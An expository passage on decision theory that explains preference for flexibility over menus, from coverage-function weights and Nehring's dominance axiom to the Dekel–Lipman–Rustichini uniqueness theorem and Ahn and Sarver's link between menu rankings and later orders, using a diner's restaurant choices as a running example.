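We calculate the weights w(S) from what the full menu loses when we remove dishes. Removing every dish in S loses the weight of every nonempty subset of S, including S itself, because the remaining menu no longer shares a dish with any of them. So w({steak}) is the loss from removing steak alone, and w({steak, chicken}) is the loss from removing both, minus w({steak}) and w({chicken}). We continue from smaller sets to larger ones. This calculation is called *conjugate Möbius inversion*. Nehring (2003) explains in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* that it comes from the theory of belief functions, which generalizes probability.

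For the diner with steak, chicken and fish, the calculation goes as follows.

| Dishes removed | Value of what remains | Loss from 1 | Weight on the removed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| chicken | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| fish | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| steak, chicken | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0 |
| steak, fish | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.45 − 0 = 0.45 |
| chicken, fish | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 |

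These weights add up to 1, the value of the full menu, so the set of all three dishes has a weight of 0.

Each weight corresponds to a step in her utility. When she is in the mood for steak, either steak or fish raises her utility from 0 to 0.5, so {steak, fish} has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Only steak raises it from 0.5 to 1, so {steak} also has a weight of 0.45. The weights of 0.05 come from her mood for chicken in the same way. When we built tastes from her ranking alone, we also got a mood in which steak and chicken satisfied her and fish didn't. That mood has a weight of 0 when we use her exact values.

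Every expected best choice breaks into steps like this, so no set smaller than the full menu can have a negative weight. The weight on the set of all dishes is her average utility from the worst dish in each mood, which can be positive or negative but adds the same amount to every menu. Conversely, if the weights on all the smaller sets are nonnegative, the menu values are expected best choices, because we can treat each set as a mood in which only its members satisfy her.

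Computer scientists call such sums *coverage functions*. Each option covers certain elements, each element has a nonnegative weight, and the value of a set of options is the total weight of the elements covered by at least one option in the set. A species covers its attributes, and a dish covers the steps in utility it would provide. Chakrabarty and Huang (2012), in *Testing Coverage Functions*, prove that the weights w(S) are unique and that a function is a coverage function exactly when none of its weights is negative.

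### A four-dish menu that fails

Submodularity does not guarantee nonnegative weights. Suppose a restaurant can offer steak, chicken, fish and pasta, and a diner values menus with one, two, three and four dishes at 0, 1, 2 and 2. Her values are monotone because they never fall as a menu grows, and submodular because the gains from each added dish, 1, 1 and 0, never rise. We can compute the weights from the losses.

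- Removing one dish loses nothing, so each single dish has a weight of 0.
- Removing two dishes loses 1, so each pair has a weight of 1.
- Removing three dishes loses 2. The three pairs among them already account for 3, so each set of three has a weight of 2 − 3 = −1.

These values are therefore not an expected best choice under any tastes and probabilities. We can also show this without the weights. Pasta adds 1 to {steak}, to {steak, chicken} and to {steak, fish}. If the values were an expected best choice, neither chicken nor fish could beat steak in any mood in which pasta beats steak, because pasta would then add less than 1 to {steak, chicken} or {steak, fish}. Pasta would therefore also add 1 to {steak, chicken, fish}, but its actual added value there is 0.

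The ranking of the menus is compatible with uncertain tastes. Suppose the diner has six equally likely moods, one for each pair of dishes, and in each mood either dish in the pair gives her utility 1 and the others give 0. A single dish is then worth 1/2, two dishes are worth 5/6, and three or four are worth 1. The ranking is the same, but the gains are now 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The two diners differ in how they compare a two-dish menu with a coin toss between a one-dish menu and a three-dish menu. The diner with values 0, 1, 2 and 2 is indifferent, whereas the diner with six moods strictly prefers the two-dish menu.

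When four dishes are interchangeable, submodularity requires only that the gain from each added dish doesn't rise. If a menu's value is the expected utility of its best dish, the gains must also fall by smaller and smaller amounts. For four dishes with independent, uniform utilities, the gains are 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20, so they fall by 1/12 and then by 1/30. In the failing example, they fall by 0 and then by 1.

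Values like these can come from a reasonable idea of variety, which is to count the independent ways in which a menu's items differ. For example, if four arrows start from one point in three-dimensional space and no three lie in the same plane, one arrow spans one dimension, two span two, and three or four span three. These counts, 1, 2, 3 and 3, are the diner's values plus 1. Mathematicians call counts of this kind *matroid rank functions*. *Complete Log Concavity of Coverage-Like Functions* (2023) notes that every coverage function is a positive sum of matroid rank functions, but this example shows that a matroid rank function need not be an expected best choice, even after we subtract a constant.

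### More opportunities in expectation

Nehring's further axiom, *indirect stochastic dominance*, rules out the failing example. Nehring describes the axiom as a preference for "more opportunities in expectation." For finitely many dishes, it requires the diner to find one act at least as good as another if, for every set of dishes, the first act is at least as likely as the second to give her a menu with something from that set.

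Suppose two coin tosses decide which menu she gets. Both offers include pasta, but the odd offer adds an odd number of other dishes and the even offer adds an even number.

| Coins | Odd offer | Even offer |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | {pasta, steak} | {pasta} |
| heads, tails | {pasta, chicken} | {pasta, steak, chicken} |
| tails, heads | {pasta, fish} | {pasta, steak, fish} |
| tails, tails | {pasta, steak, chicken, fish} | {pasta, chicken, fish} |

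Both offers always include pasta. Each includes steak with probability 1/2 and at least one of steak and chicken with probability 3/4, and the same probabilities hold for the other single dishes and pairs among steak, chicken and fish. The only difference is that the odd offer always includes at least one of these three dishes, while the even offer includes none of them a quarter of the time. By the axiom, the diner must find the odd offer at least as good. But if menus with zero, one, two and three of these dishes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 2, the odd offer is worth (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25 and the even offer is worth (0 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5.

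Anyone who values menus by expected best choice obeys the axiom. In any given mood, a menu gives her a utility of at least t exactly when it includes a dish she then rates at t or higher. Suppose that, for every set of dishes, one act is at least as likely as another to include something from that set. Then it is also at least as likely to reach every level of utility, so it gives her at least as good a choice on average.

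We can use odd and even offers to prove the converse. Take any set S smaller than the full menu, and let both offers always include every dish outside S. The odd offer adds an odd number of dishes from S and the even offer adds an even number, with all such combinations equally likely. Only the odd offer is certain to include something from S, but the two offers are equally likely to include something from any other set. The odd offer's expected value minus the even offer's is therefore w(S) divided by the number of combinations in each offer. The axiom requires this difference to be nonnegative, so w(S) can't be negative. This gives Nehring's theorem for finitely many dishes: a diner whose choices among acts satisfy Savage's axioms maximizes her expected best choice if and only if she also satisfies indirect stochastic dominance.

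If S has one dish, the comparison between offers tests menu monotonicity, and if S has two, the comparison tests submodularity. With three or more, it can detect failures that those two tests miss, but it needs more data. An observer can refute submodularity with the values of four menus: two menus, their union and their intersection. The comparison in the table uses eight. Chakrabarty and Huang construct submodular functions on m options that are not coverage functions, but proving this takes the values of at least 2^(m/4) sets, which is 1,024 sets for 40 options. Recovering the weights is much easier if we know that the function is a coverage function and that only a few sets have positive weight. With n such sets, their method needs a number of values roughly proportional to m × n.

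Even if we know the weights exactly, we can't tell how likely each mood is. The weight of 0.45 on {steak} came from a probability of 0.9 and a step in utility of 0.5, but a probability of 0.45 and a step of 1 would give the same weight. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, calls this the fundamental indeterminacy of Kreps's model and its variations. If we halve the probability of a mood and double the utilities in it, the value of every menu stays the same.

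## Can the possible future tastes be read off the ranking?

We can't ask how likely each taste is until we know which tastes the diner might have, and her ranking of restaurants doesn't determine that either. Suppose the possible dishes are steak, chicken and fish, and she simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Dekel and colleagues explain this ranking with two different sets of tastes, which we can call the tied tastes and the strict tastes.

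| | Tied 1 | Tied 2 | Tied 3 | Strict 1 | Strict 2 | Strict 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under each tied taste she has a favorite and is indifferent between the other two dishes. Under each strict taste she ranks all three dishes without ties, so the two sets have no taste in common. If we add up the utility of a menu's best dish under each taste, the total for a single dish is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 with the tied tastes and 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 with the strict ones. The total for any two dishes is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 with either set, and for all three it is 6. Longer menus therefore rank higher with either set.

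Three tastes explain the ranking, and so do all six together, which give values of 7, 10 and 12. We therefore can't measure how uncertain the diner is by counting her tastes.

An observer could use Nehring's coin tosses between restaurants to tell the tied tastes from the strict ones, because a second and third dish add 1 and 1 with the tied tastes but 2 and 1 with the strict ones. But some sets of tastes can't be told apart this way. If each strict taste is split into its steps, as in the calculation of weights above, Strict 1 becomes a mood in which only steak satisfies her and a mood in which either steak or fish does. The three strict tastes become six all-or-nothing moods, which give every menu of dishes the same value as the strict tastes do. An observer therefore can't tell from her ranking of coin tosses between restaurants whether she has the three strict tastes or the six moods.

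### Putting lotteries on the menu

Dekel and colleagues move the coin toss onto the menu. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an order that brings chicken or fish with equal chances. The diner picks a lottery after she knows her taste, and only then does the coin decide what she eats. They assume that each of her possible tastes is an *expected-utility* preference, which values a lottery β by the average utility of its outcomes:

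U(β, s) = Σ β(b) U(b, s), where the sum runs over the dishes b.

Suppose a menu has two items, steak and the chicken–fish lottery, and the restaurant adds a third, a lottery with equal chances of steak and chicken.

| Possible tastes | Best utilities before | Best utilities after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict | 2, 1, 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
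| Six all-or-nothing moods | 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 5 | 5 |

Only a diner with the strict tastes wants the new item. Under Strict 2, her utility is 2 for chicken, 1 for steak and 0 for fish, so the steak–chicken lottery gives her 1.5, while steak and the chicken–fish lottery give her 1 each. If we split Strict 2 into two moods, the new item is no longer useful. When only chicken satisfies her, the chicken–fish lottery is as good as the steak–chicken lottery, and when either chicken or steak satisfies her, she can order steak. We can distinguish the tied tastes from the six moods with other menus of lotteries.

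Dekel and colleagues admit that a menu of lotteries is artificial when the choice is about food. But they argue that a diner really cares about spices, temperature and texture, so an unfamiliar dish is already something like a lottery over these. Lotteries are more natural in other settings, such as games in which players randomize, or the visit distributions of an artificial agent, which give how often the agent can expect to be in each state.

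### The axioms and what each one buys

The conditions on her ranking use mixtures of two menus. The mixture λx + (1 − λ)y contains every lottery that gives one item from x with probability λ and one item from y with probability 1 − λ. For example, mixing {steak, chicken} with {fish} at λ = 1/2 gives a menu of two lotteries, one with equal chances of steak and fish and the other with equal chances of chicken and fish. We write conv(x) for the menu that contains every item of x and every lottery over those items. The symbol ≻ means "strictly better than", ≽ means "at least as good as", and ~ means "exactly as good as".

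| Axiom | Statement | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Order | She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are transitive. | Together with continuity, a number V(x) for every menu |
| Continuity | If x ≻ y, then every menu close enough to x is better than y, and x is better than every menu close enough to y. | Values that don't jump when lotteries change slightly |
| Indifference to randomization | x ~ conv(x) | A unique set of expected-utility tastes |
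| Independence | If x ≻ x′, then λx + (1 − λ)y ≻ λx′ + (1 − λ)y, for every menu y and every λ above 0 and up to 1. | A sum over tastes |
| Monotonicity | If x′ contains x, then x′ ≽ x. | Weights that are never negative |

A further axiom, nontriviality, requires only that she is not indifferent among all menus.

The argument for indifference to randomization is that someone with an expected-utility taste gains nothing by randomizing. A lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its items, so no lottery over items in x is better than the best item in x. *Closure operators (2022)* relates this axiom to the function f in Kreps's proof, which maps a menu to the largest menu it dominates. Taking the convex hull, conv(x), is also a closure operator, but the theorist chooses it in advance, whereas Kreps derived f from the ranking.

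Dekel and colleagues defend independence in two steps. First, suppose a coin toss sends the diner either to a restaurant with {steak, chicken} or to one with {fish}. If she prefers another menu to {steak, chicken}, she should also prefer the coin toss with that menu in its place, because the two plans differ only if the coin lands that way. The second step replaces the coin toss between restaurants with the mixed menu, which offers the steak–fish and chicken–fish lotteries. She will choose steak–fish exactly when she prefers steak to chicken, so her chances of each dish are the same as before, and she should not care whether the coin lands before or after she orders. Given order and continuity, independence implies indifference to randomization.

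Under Kreps's ordinal submodularity, if x ~ x ∪ x′, then adding x′ to x ∪ x″ brings no strict gain. We don't have to add this condition to the list, because it follows from independence and monotonicity.

1. Mixing each of these larger menus equally with x preserves the gain, so ½x + ½(x ∪ x′ ∪ x″) ≻ ½x + ½(x ∪ x″).
2. Since x ~ x ∪ x′, the right-hand side is exactly as good as ½(x ∪ x′) + ½(x ∪ x″).
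3. But this last menu contains every lottery in ½x + ½(x ∪ x′ ∪ x″). If a lottery there combines an item of x with an item of x′, we can take the x′ item from x ∪ x′ and the x item from x ∪ x″. By monotonicity it can't be worse, which contradicts step 1.

### The uniqueness theorem

With lotteries on the menu, Kreps's ordinal formula becomes an *ordinal expected-utility representation*:

V(x) = u(best expected utility in x under taste 1, under taste 2, …),

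where u is strictly increasing. In an *additive expected-utility representation*, u is a weighted sum:

V(x) = Σ μ(s) max U(β, s), where the sum runs over s and the maximum over β in x.

If there are infinitely many tastes, an integral replaces the sum. Dekel and colleagues also define a *weak* representation, in which u doesn't have to be increasing, but every taste must affect the comparison of some pair of menus. The pessimist who values a menu by the mood it suits least has a weak representation but no ordinal one.

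A ranking has a weak representation exactly when it satisfies order, continuity, nontriviality and indifference to randomization. If one of its weak representations has finitely many tastes, they all have the same tastes. If there are infinitely many tastes, the set of tastes is unique except for those that are limits of others in the set.

An additive representation requires independence as well, and if monotonicity also holds, every weight μ(s) is positive. V(x) is then an expected best choice.

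### Menus as shapes

The proof describes each menu by the highest utility it can offer to each conceivable taste. With three dishes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are steak, chicken and fish. A taste is the direction across the triangle in which utility rises fastest. Adding a constant to a taste's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries. We can therefore require the utilities of the three dishes to add up to 0 and their squares to add up to 1, and the possible tastes then form a circle of directions.

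For each direction s, let

σ(s) = max Σ β(b) s(b), where the sum runs over the dishes and the maximum over lotteries β in the menu.

This is the menu's *support function*, which measures how far the menu extends in each direction. If we know σ(s), we can draw a line across the triangle at that distance and discard everything beyond it. Doing this for every direction leaves only the menu, if the menu is convex, meaning that it contains every lottery over its own items. By indifference to randomization, we can replace any menu with a convex one, so we lose nothing by working with support functions.

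The rest of the proof relies mainly on two properties of support functions. A convex menu contains another exactly when its support function is at least as high in every direction, and the support function of a mixture of menus is the same mixture of their support functions. Independence allows us to choose V so that the value of a mixture is the mixture of the values, which makes V a linear function of σ. By the Riesz representation theorem, a continuous linear function of this kind is a weighted sum or integral of the values σ(s). Each σ(s) is the best utility available under taste s, so this is the additive formula, with weights given by the theorem.

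Support functions also show why the tastes are unique. Suppose two representations give the same ranking, but only one includes the taste s₀. Draw a menu with a straight edge facing each taste in either representation, then remove the edge facing s₀ so that the menu extends a little further there. The best utility rises under s₀ and stays the same under every other taste. The representation without s₀ implies that she is indifferent to any such change. Because both representations give the same ranking, s₀ never affects her choice between menus, so it cannot be in the other representation either. The steak–chicken lottery in the earlier test was a small version of this, since among the strict tastes it raised the best utility only under Strict 2.

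### What the tastes tell an observer

Once the set of tastes is unique, we can use it to compare two people. Dekel and colleagues call Beth more uncertain than Ann if, whenever Ann cares whether a menu includes some extra items, Beth does too. If Beth is more uncertain and has finitely many possible tastes, those tastes include all of Ann's. The comparison doesn't depend on how likely the tastes are, so someone who gives a craving for chicken a chance of one in a million counts as no less uncertain than someone who gives it one in two.

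Once menus can include lotteries, adding over tastes also becomes a real restriction. The diner described earlier multiplies her best utilities under two of the tied tastes and adds her best utility under the third. When menus contained only dishes, a sum over different tastes fitted her ranking. She values steak alone at 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and chicken alone at 1 × 2 + 1 = 3, but she values a lottery with equal chances of steak and chicken at 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25. Because she values the two dishes equally, any sum over expected-utility tastes would make the lottery as good as each dish. Her preference for this one lottery over either dish therefore shows an observer that she doesn't add.

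All of this assumes that her future tastes are expected-utility preferences. Suppose a diner is certain of her taste but hates suspense. She rates a lottery by its chance of steak or its chance of chicken, whichever is larger, and gives no credit for fish. This taste is not an expected-utility preference, because she rates steak and chicken at 1 each but an even chance of the two at only 0.5. Her ranking of menus still satisfies indifference to randomization. The theorem therefore represents it with two expected-utility tastes, one for steak and one for chicken, and a u that takes the larger of the two best utilities, so an observer would infer two possible tastes when she has only one.

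Dekel and colleagues show that this can't happen if u is strictly increasing. For any ranking with an ordinal expected-utility representation, the expected-utility tastes are the smallest set that works, even if we allow other kinds of taste. When that set is finite, any different set must be larger.

### Probabilities still mix with utility

When menus contain lotteries, the ranking identifies the possible future tastes but not their probabilities, because halving a taste's probability and doubling its utilities doesn't change the value of any menu.

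The theories of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann avoid this problem by assuming that a prize is equally valuable in every state of the world. We can't assume that about dinner, because the diner values flexibility only if her tastes vary. Dekel and colleagues suggest making the assumption about something else, such as money, since she may know how she will value a dollar even if she doesn't know what she will want to eat.

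For example, suppose a dollar is worth the same to Carla and Dora in every mood. Carla thinks there is a 10% chance that she will value chicken $20 more than steak, and Dora thinks there is a 20% chance that she will value it $10 more. Otherwise both will want steak. If a steak restaurant adds chicken at the same price, each of them gains $2 on average. But if it charges $5 extra for chicken, Carla gains 0.1 × $15 = $1.50 and Dora gains 0.2 × $5 = $1. The surcharge costs each of them $5 times the probability that she will pay it, so an observer can work out the probabilities. Dekel and colleagues sketched a representation of this kind but left its axioms to later research. Another approach is to watch what the diner orders at the restaurant.

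### Tastes with negative weight

The uniqueness theorem doesn't require monotonicity. If we drop that axiom but keep independence, some tastes can have negative weights, as in the earlier formulas that allowed for temptation. A negative weight represents a wish to commit to a smaller menu.

When menus contain only dishes, an observer can't tell which tastes these are. Dekel and colleagues give an example with five tastes.

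| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fish | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One formula for a menu's value is 2A + 5B − 3C + D, where each letter stands for the highest utility available on the menu under one possible taste. Another formula is −A + 6B + 3E.

| Menu | 2A + 5B − 3C + D | −A + 6B + 3E |
|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken} | 9 | 11 |
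| {steak, chicken, fish} | 8 | 10 |
| {steak, fish} | 7 | 7 |
| {steak} | 6 | 6 |
| {chicken} | 4 | 5 |
| {chicken, fish} | 3 | 4 |
| {fish} | 1 | 1 |

The two columns rank the menus in the same order, but taste A has a positive weight in one formula and a negative weight in the other. The diner's choice between chicken and a lottery can show which formula is right. A 70% chance of steak and a 30% chance of fish is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 under both formulas. She would prefer this lottery to chicken if the formula with D is right, and chicken to the lottery if the formula with E is right. In general, the ranking of menus of lotteries determines the sign of every weight. Under independence, each taste also has the same sign in every comparison, so she can't want flexibility for a taste on one menu and protection from it on another.

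Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation is a special case. They assume that the union of two menus never ranks above both or below both. According to Dekel and colleagues, this effectively leaves either a single taste or a pair of tastes, one of which has negative weight. The assumption rules out some ordinary temptations. For example, someone who fears craving sweet snacks and also fears craving salty ones could rank a menu with a healthy, a sweet and a salty snack below both the menu with only the healthy and sweet snacks and the menu with only the healthy and salty ones.

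The sign of a weight doesn't reveal the motive behind it. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, a physician wants fewer options because she expects criticism in hindsight. Half of her patients are of type 1 and half of type 2, and a test tells her which type is more likely, with 60% confidence. With two standard treatments, her best choices give an average utility of 6, and someone who knew each patient's type could achieve 8. Adding an experimental treatment raises these figures to 6.5 and 10. If she loses K for every unit by which her result falls short of the best possible in hindsight, the standard menu is worth 6 − 2K and the longer one 6.5 − 3.5K. She prefers not to have the experimental treatment available if K is more than 1/3. In this model the negative weight falls on the preferences of someone who knows the patient's type, and the physician feels no temptation.

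### What the 2007 corrigendum repaired

Two of the theorems that Dekel and colleagues published in 2001 needed stronger axioms, which they supplied in a corrigendum written with Todd Sarver.

The theorem on ordinal representations assumed only that any strict gain from adding items to a menu survives when both menus are mixed with a third, which is weaker than full independence. Jacob Sagi found a ranking that satisfies this assumption but has no ordinal representation. Suppose a diner has two possible tastes and values a menu by multiplying the best utility it offers under each. Option a has utilities 0 and 0, option b has 0 and 1, and option c has 2 and 2. Adding b to {a} changes nothing, since the product is still 0. But if we mix both menus equally with {c}, adding b raises the value from 1 × 1 = 1 to 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The corrected axiom also requires indifference to survive mixing.

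The theorem on additive representations needed a stronger form of continuity when weights can be negative. The new axiom, *L continuity*, ensures that the values of two menus differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This distance is the smallest d such that every item in either menu is within d of some item in the other.

The counterexample to the old version uses an infinite sequence of tastes that approach a limiting taste s*. For each taste in the sequence, take the menu's best utility under that taste minus its best utility under s*. The menu's score is the sum of these differences. The nth difference is at most 1/n², so the sum is finite and the ranking satisfies the original axioms. But the best utility under s* is subtracted infinitely many times, and no finite weight on s* can represent that.

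This problem doesn't arise if there are finitely many tastes or if the ranking is monotone. The additive theorem was therefore already correct for expected best choice, where all the weights are positive.

### When she can't list what might happen

Dekel and colleagues wanted a unique set of tastes mainly to develop the model of unforeseen contingencies that Kreps proposed in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992). *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998), a survey of such models, distinguishes an unforeseen contingency from an event that someone has considered and given a probability of zero. Telling someone that an event might or might not happen can change her decision if she has never thought of it, but makes no difference if she has already dismissed it.

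Kreps's proposal concerns someone who signs a contract that gives her a menu f(s) in each situation s that she can foresee. She values the contract at

V(f) = Σ Σ max U(b, θ, s), where the sums run over s and θ, and the maximum over b in f(s).

Here θ stands for whatever her description of the situation leaves out. If her descriptions were complete, she could just as well specify one action for each situation, so if she insists on keeping several actions available within a situation, she must expect to learn something her description omits.

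The survey expresses doubt that this is yet a satisfactory model of unforeseen contingencies, because the formula makes the decision maker very similar to someone in Savage's theory who has foreseen everything. It also cites Maskin and Tirole's argument that if both parties to a contract can foresee the possible payoffs, a well-designed procedure can induce them to report truthfully what has happened. Failing to foresee the physical events would then make no difference to what they can achieve, although people who write contracts seem to think that it does.

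Dekel and colleagues thought the theory lacked a counterpart to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments. Savage had shown that people who satisfy his axioms treat unknown probabilities like known ones, and Ellsberg found reasonable choices that violate those axioms. Dekel and colleagues asked for a reasonable response to unforeseen contingencies that would violate their own axioms.

Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, replied that such a person might want to toss a coin. She may be indifferent between steak and chicken but suspect that, whichever she orders, some detail she hasn't thought of will spoil it. They compare her to someone playing against a malevolent nature. The coin protects her only if it lands after nature moves, because nature must then fill in the details without knowing which dish she will get. She therefore cares when the coin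 lands, so the second step in the defense of independence fails.

They propose two formulas. In the first, she learns her taste before she orders but doesn't know the probabilities, so she considers a range of them and uses the least favorable. In the second, she still doesn't know her taste when she orders, so she values each item by its worst case. Suppose she wants either steak or chicken, with utility 1 for the right dish and 0 for the wrong one. The table compares both formulas with expected best choice, using a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the probability of wanting steak.

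| Menu | Learns her taste, equal odds | Learns her taste, odds unknown | Never learns her taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| {chicken} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| {coin toss} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {steak, chicken} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {steak, chicken, coin toss} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the odds are unknown, she prefers the coin toss to either dish, which violates independence. But she doesn't need a coin toss on a menu that already offers both dishes, so indifference to randomization holds and the uniqueness theorem still applies. If she never learns her taste, she wants the coin toss even when the menu offers both dishes. That violates indifference to randomization, so an observer can no longer use the theorem to recover her tastes.

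This meets the request for a reasonable violation, but the behavior may not be specific to unforeseen contingencies. Both formulas resemble existing models of people who know everything that could happen and are cautious because they don't know the probabilities. The 1998 survey had already suggested that there might be no formal way to separate the two kinds of behavior. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, raise the separate concern that economic decisions help to create the future they are about, so no list of possibilities could be complete in advance. They cite Sagi's criticism that models of menu choice are static.

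Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, distinguishes unforeseen events from events with unknown probabilities, but the distinction requires a setting in which people make decisions over time. A ranking of menus records what someone would choose at a single point in time, before any unforeseen event has happened.

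## Do later choices match the flexibility that was valued?

So far our observer has seen only which restaurants the diner prefers. If she also sees what the diner orders over many evenings, she can check whether the diner has the tastes implied by the ranking of menus and learn how often each taste occurs. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) work out what an observer can learn from the two kinds of data together.

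They assume that the diner ranks menus of lotteries by expected best choice, with finitely many tastes. They describe her orders with a 2006 model by Gul and Pesendorfer, in which she has one of several expected-utility tastes each evening and orders the best item for it. The probability of an order is therefore the total probability of the tastes that favor it. If several items tie for best, she picks one by some rule. We write ρ(β, x) for the probability that she orders item β from menu x.

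The tastes that explain how she ranks menus may differ from those that explain what she orders. For example, she might reserve a table as if she could want chicken and then order steak every time.

### Two axioms that link value and use

Ahn and Sarver's first axiom is that an option that adds value is sometimes chosen:

If x ∪ {β} ≻ x, then ρ(β, x ∪ {β}) > 0.

In their setting this is equivalent to *consequentialism*, the condition that two menus are equally good if she orders the same items from them with the same probabilities. Someone who resists temptation can violate it. She might order a salad whether or not the menu has hamburgers, but prefer the menu without them.

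The converse would be that an option that is sometimes chosen adds value, which is too strong. If a restaurant lists two identical steaks, the diner may toss a coin and order each of them half the time, but she would lose nothing if the restaurant dropped one. The second axiom excludes such ties by changing the options slightly. If there is a 1% chance that the kitchen will burn the second steak, she stops ordering it. On an evening when she really wants chicken, she still orders it despite a 1% chance that it will be burnt. The axiom is:

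Suppose that, for every item γ close enough to β and every menu y close enough to x, she sometimes orders γ from y ∪ {γ}. Then she strictly prefers x ∪ {β} to x.

Here β is an item not already in x. Ahn and Sarver prove that both axioms hold if and only if one set of tastes, with one set of probabilities and utilities, explains both her ranking and her orders.

Their proof uses a menu on which every taste has its own favorite. With three dishes, the lotteries form a triangle, and we can draw a small circle around its center. Each taste's favorite point on the circle is the one farthest in that taste's direction. The menu consists of the favorite points of all the tastes that explain either her ranking or her orders.

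- Suppose her ranking implies that she might have taste s. Removing the favorite point of s then makes the menu worse. By the first axiom she sometimes orders that point, and she would do so only if she had taste s.
- Suppose instead that her orders show that she sometimes has taste s. She then orders its favorite point, and would still order it if the options changed slightly. By the second axiom the point adds value to the menu, so her ranking must also allow for taste s.

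### From orders to probabilities

An observer can't separate the probability of a taste from its strength using only a ranking of menus, but can by seeing what the diner later orders. Suppose she values {steak, chicken} at 1, {steak} at 0.9 and {chicken} at 0.1. If the menus include lotteries, an observer can infer these values from her ranking, apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, at these values she is indifferent between {steak} and a mixture of 8/9 {steak, chicken} and 1/9 {chicken}.

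Adding chicken to {steak} raises the menu's value by 0.1. This gain equals the probability that she will want chicken times how much she then prefers it to steak. If she orders chicken from {steak, chicken} on 20% of evenings, she must prefer it by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 on those evenings. Adding steak to {chicken} raises the menu's value by 0.9, so on the other 80% of evenings she prefers steak by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125.

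| Share of evenings on which she orders chicken | How much she prefers chicken when she orders it | How much she prefers steak when she orders it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

All four diners in the table rank menus in the same way, including menus of lotteries. An observer who saw only what they ordered would know how often each diner wants chicken but not how much it matters to that diner. Menu rankings and orders together determine the probabilities uniquely. They also determine the utilities, up to adding a constant in each mood and multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number. We can therefore say that the diner in the first row gets more than five times as much from having her preferred dish on chicken evenings as on steak evenings. A restaurant owner could use this to work out what the diner would lose on a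 chicken evening if chicken were sold out.

The calculation assumes that she expects to want chicken as often as she later orders it. Suppose that in the afternoon she believes she will want chicken one evening in ten and will then prefer it by 1, but she orders it only one evening in fifty. Both axioms still hold, because they require only that valued options have some chance of being chosen. The theorem would describe her as someone who correctly expects to want chicken one evening in fifty and then prefers it by 5. Ahn and Sarver call their choice of probabilities a normalization, and argue that it is more compelling than assuming that utilities are the same in every state, because it is based on observed choices. Their axioms therefore test whether she foresees the right tastes, but not whether she foresees how often she will have them.

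An observer could test the frequencies with the surcharge that distinguished Carla from Dora, by comparing how often the diner expects to pay it with how often she does. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, develops a different test for beliefs about events the observer can also see. For example, an employer may believe that applicants from one group are more likely to do a job well, and the observer can compare this belief with how the job turns out. The observer has no such separate record of what a diner wants.

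### When the two kinds of data disagree

If the diner strictly prefers to have chicken available but never orders it, she violates the first axiom. She may have been wrong about what she would want, or she may value having a choice for its own sake. When the second axiom holds without the first, she anticipated every taste she turns out to have, but she may also have anticipated others that never occur. Ahn and Sarver suggest that this could describe a pure preference for freedom of choice.

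If she orders an option that she saw no value in having, and a tie doesn't explain it, she violates the second axiom. Suppose she values {steak, chicken} exactly as much as the menu that adds fish, but from the longer menu she orders steak on 60% of evenings, chicken on 30% and fish on 10%. She ranked the menus as if she would never want fish. If the first axiom still holds, we can describe her as expecting to want steak with probability 2/3 and chicken with probability 1/3, the same 2:1 ratio in which she orders them. We also know that she wants fish 10% of the time, but not how strongly she prefers it then, because her taste for fish doesn't affect her ranking of menus.

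Dekel and colleagues could not say whether the person in their theorem really foresees her possible tastes. An observer can find out from what she orders, if her ranking of menus stays the same while the observer collects the orders. But Ahn and Sarver point out that after her first fish dinner she will probably see some value in having fish on the menu, which would change her ranking. Ahn and Sarver's model also leaves out people who suspect that their list of possible tastes is incomplete.

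### Probabilities from the weather

Sadowski identifies the probabilities without observing any orders. The diner instead ranks plans that give her different menus depending on something public, such as the weather. She values a plan g at

V(g) = Σ φ(i) Σ μᵢ(s) max U(β, s), where the first sum runs over the weather i, the second over tastes s, and the maximum over β in g(i).

Here φ(i), which we assume is known, is the probability of weather i, and μᵢ(s) is the probability of taste s in that weather. The weather can affect how likely she is to want chicken but not how much she prefers it when she does.

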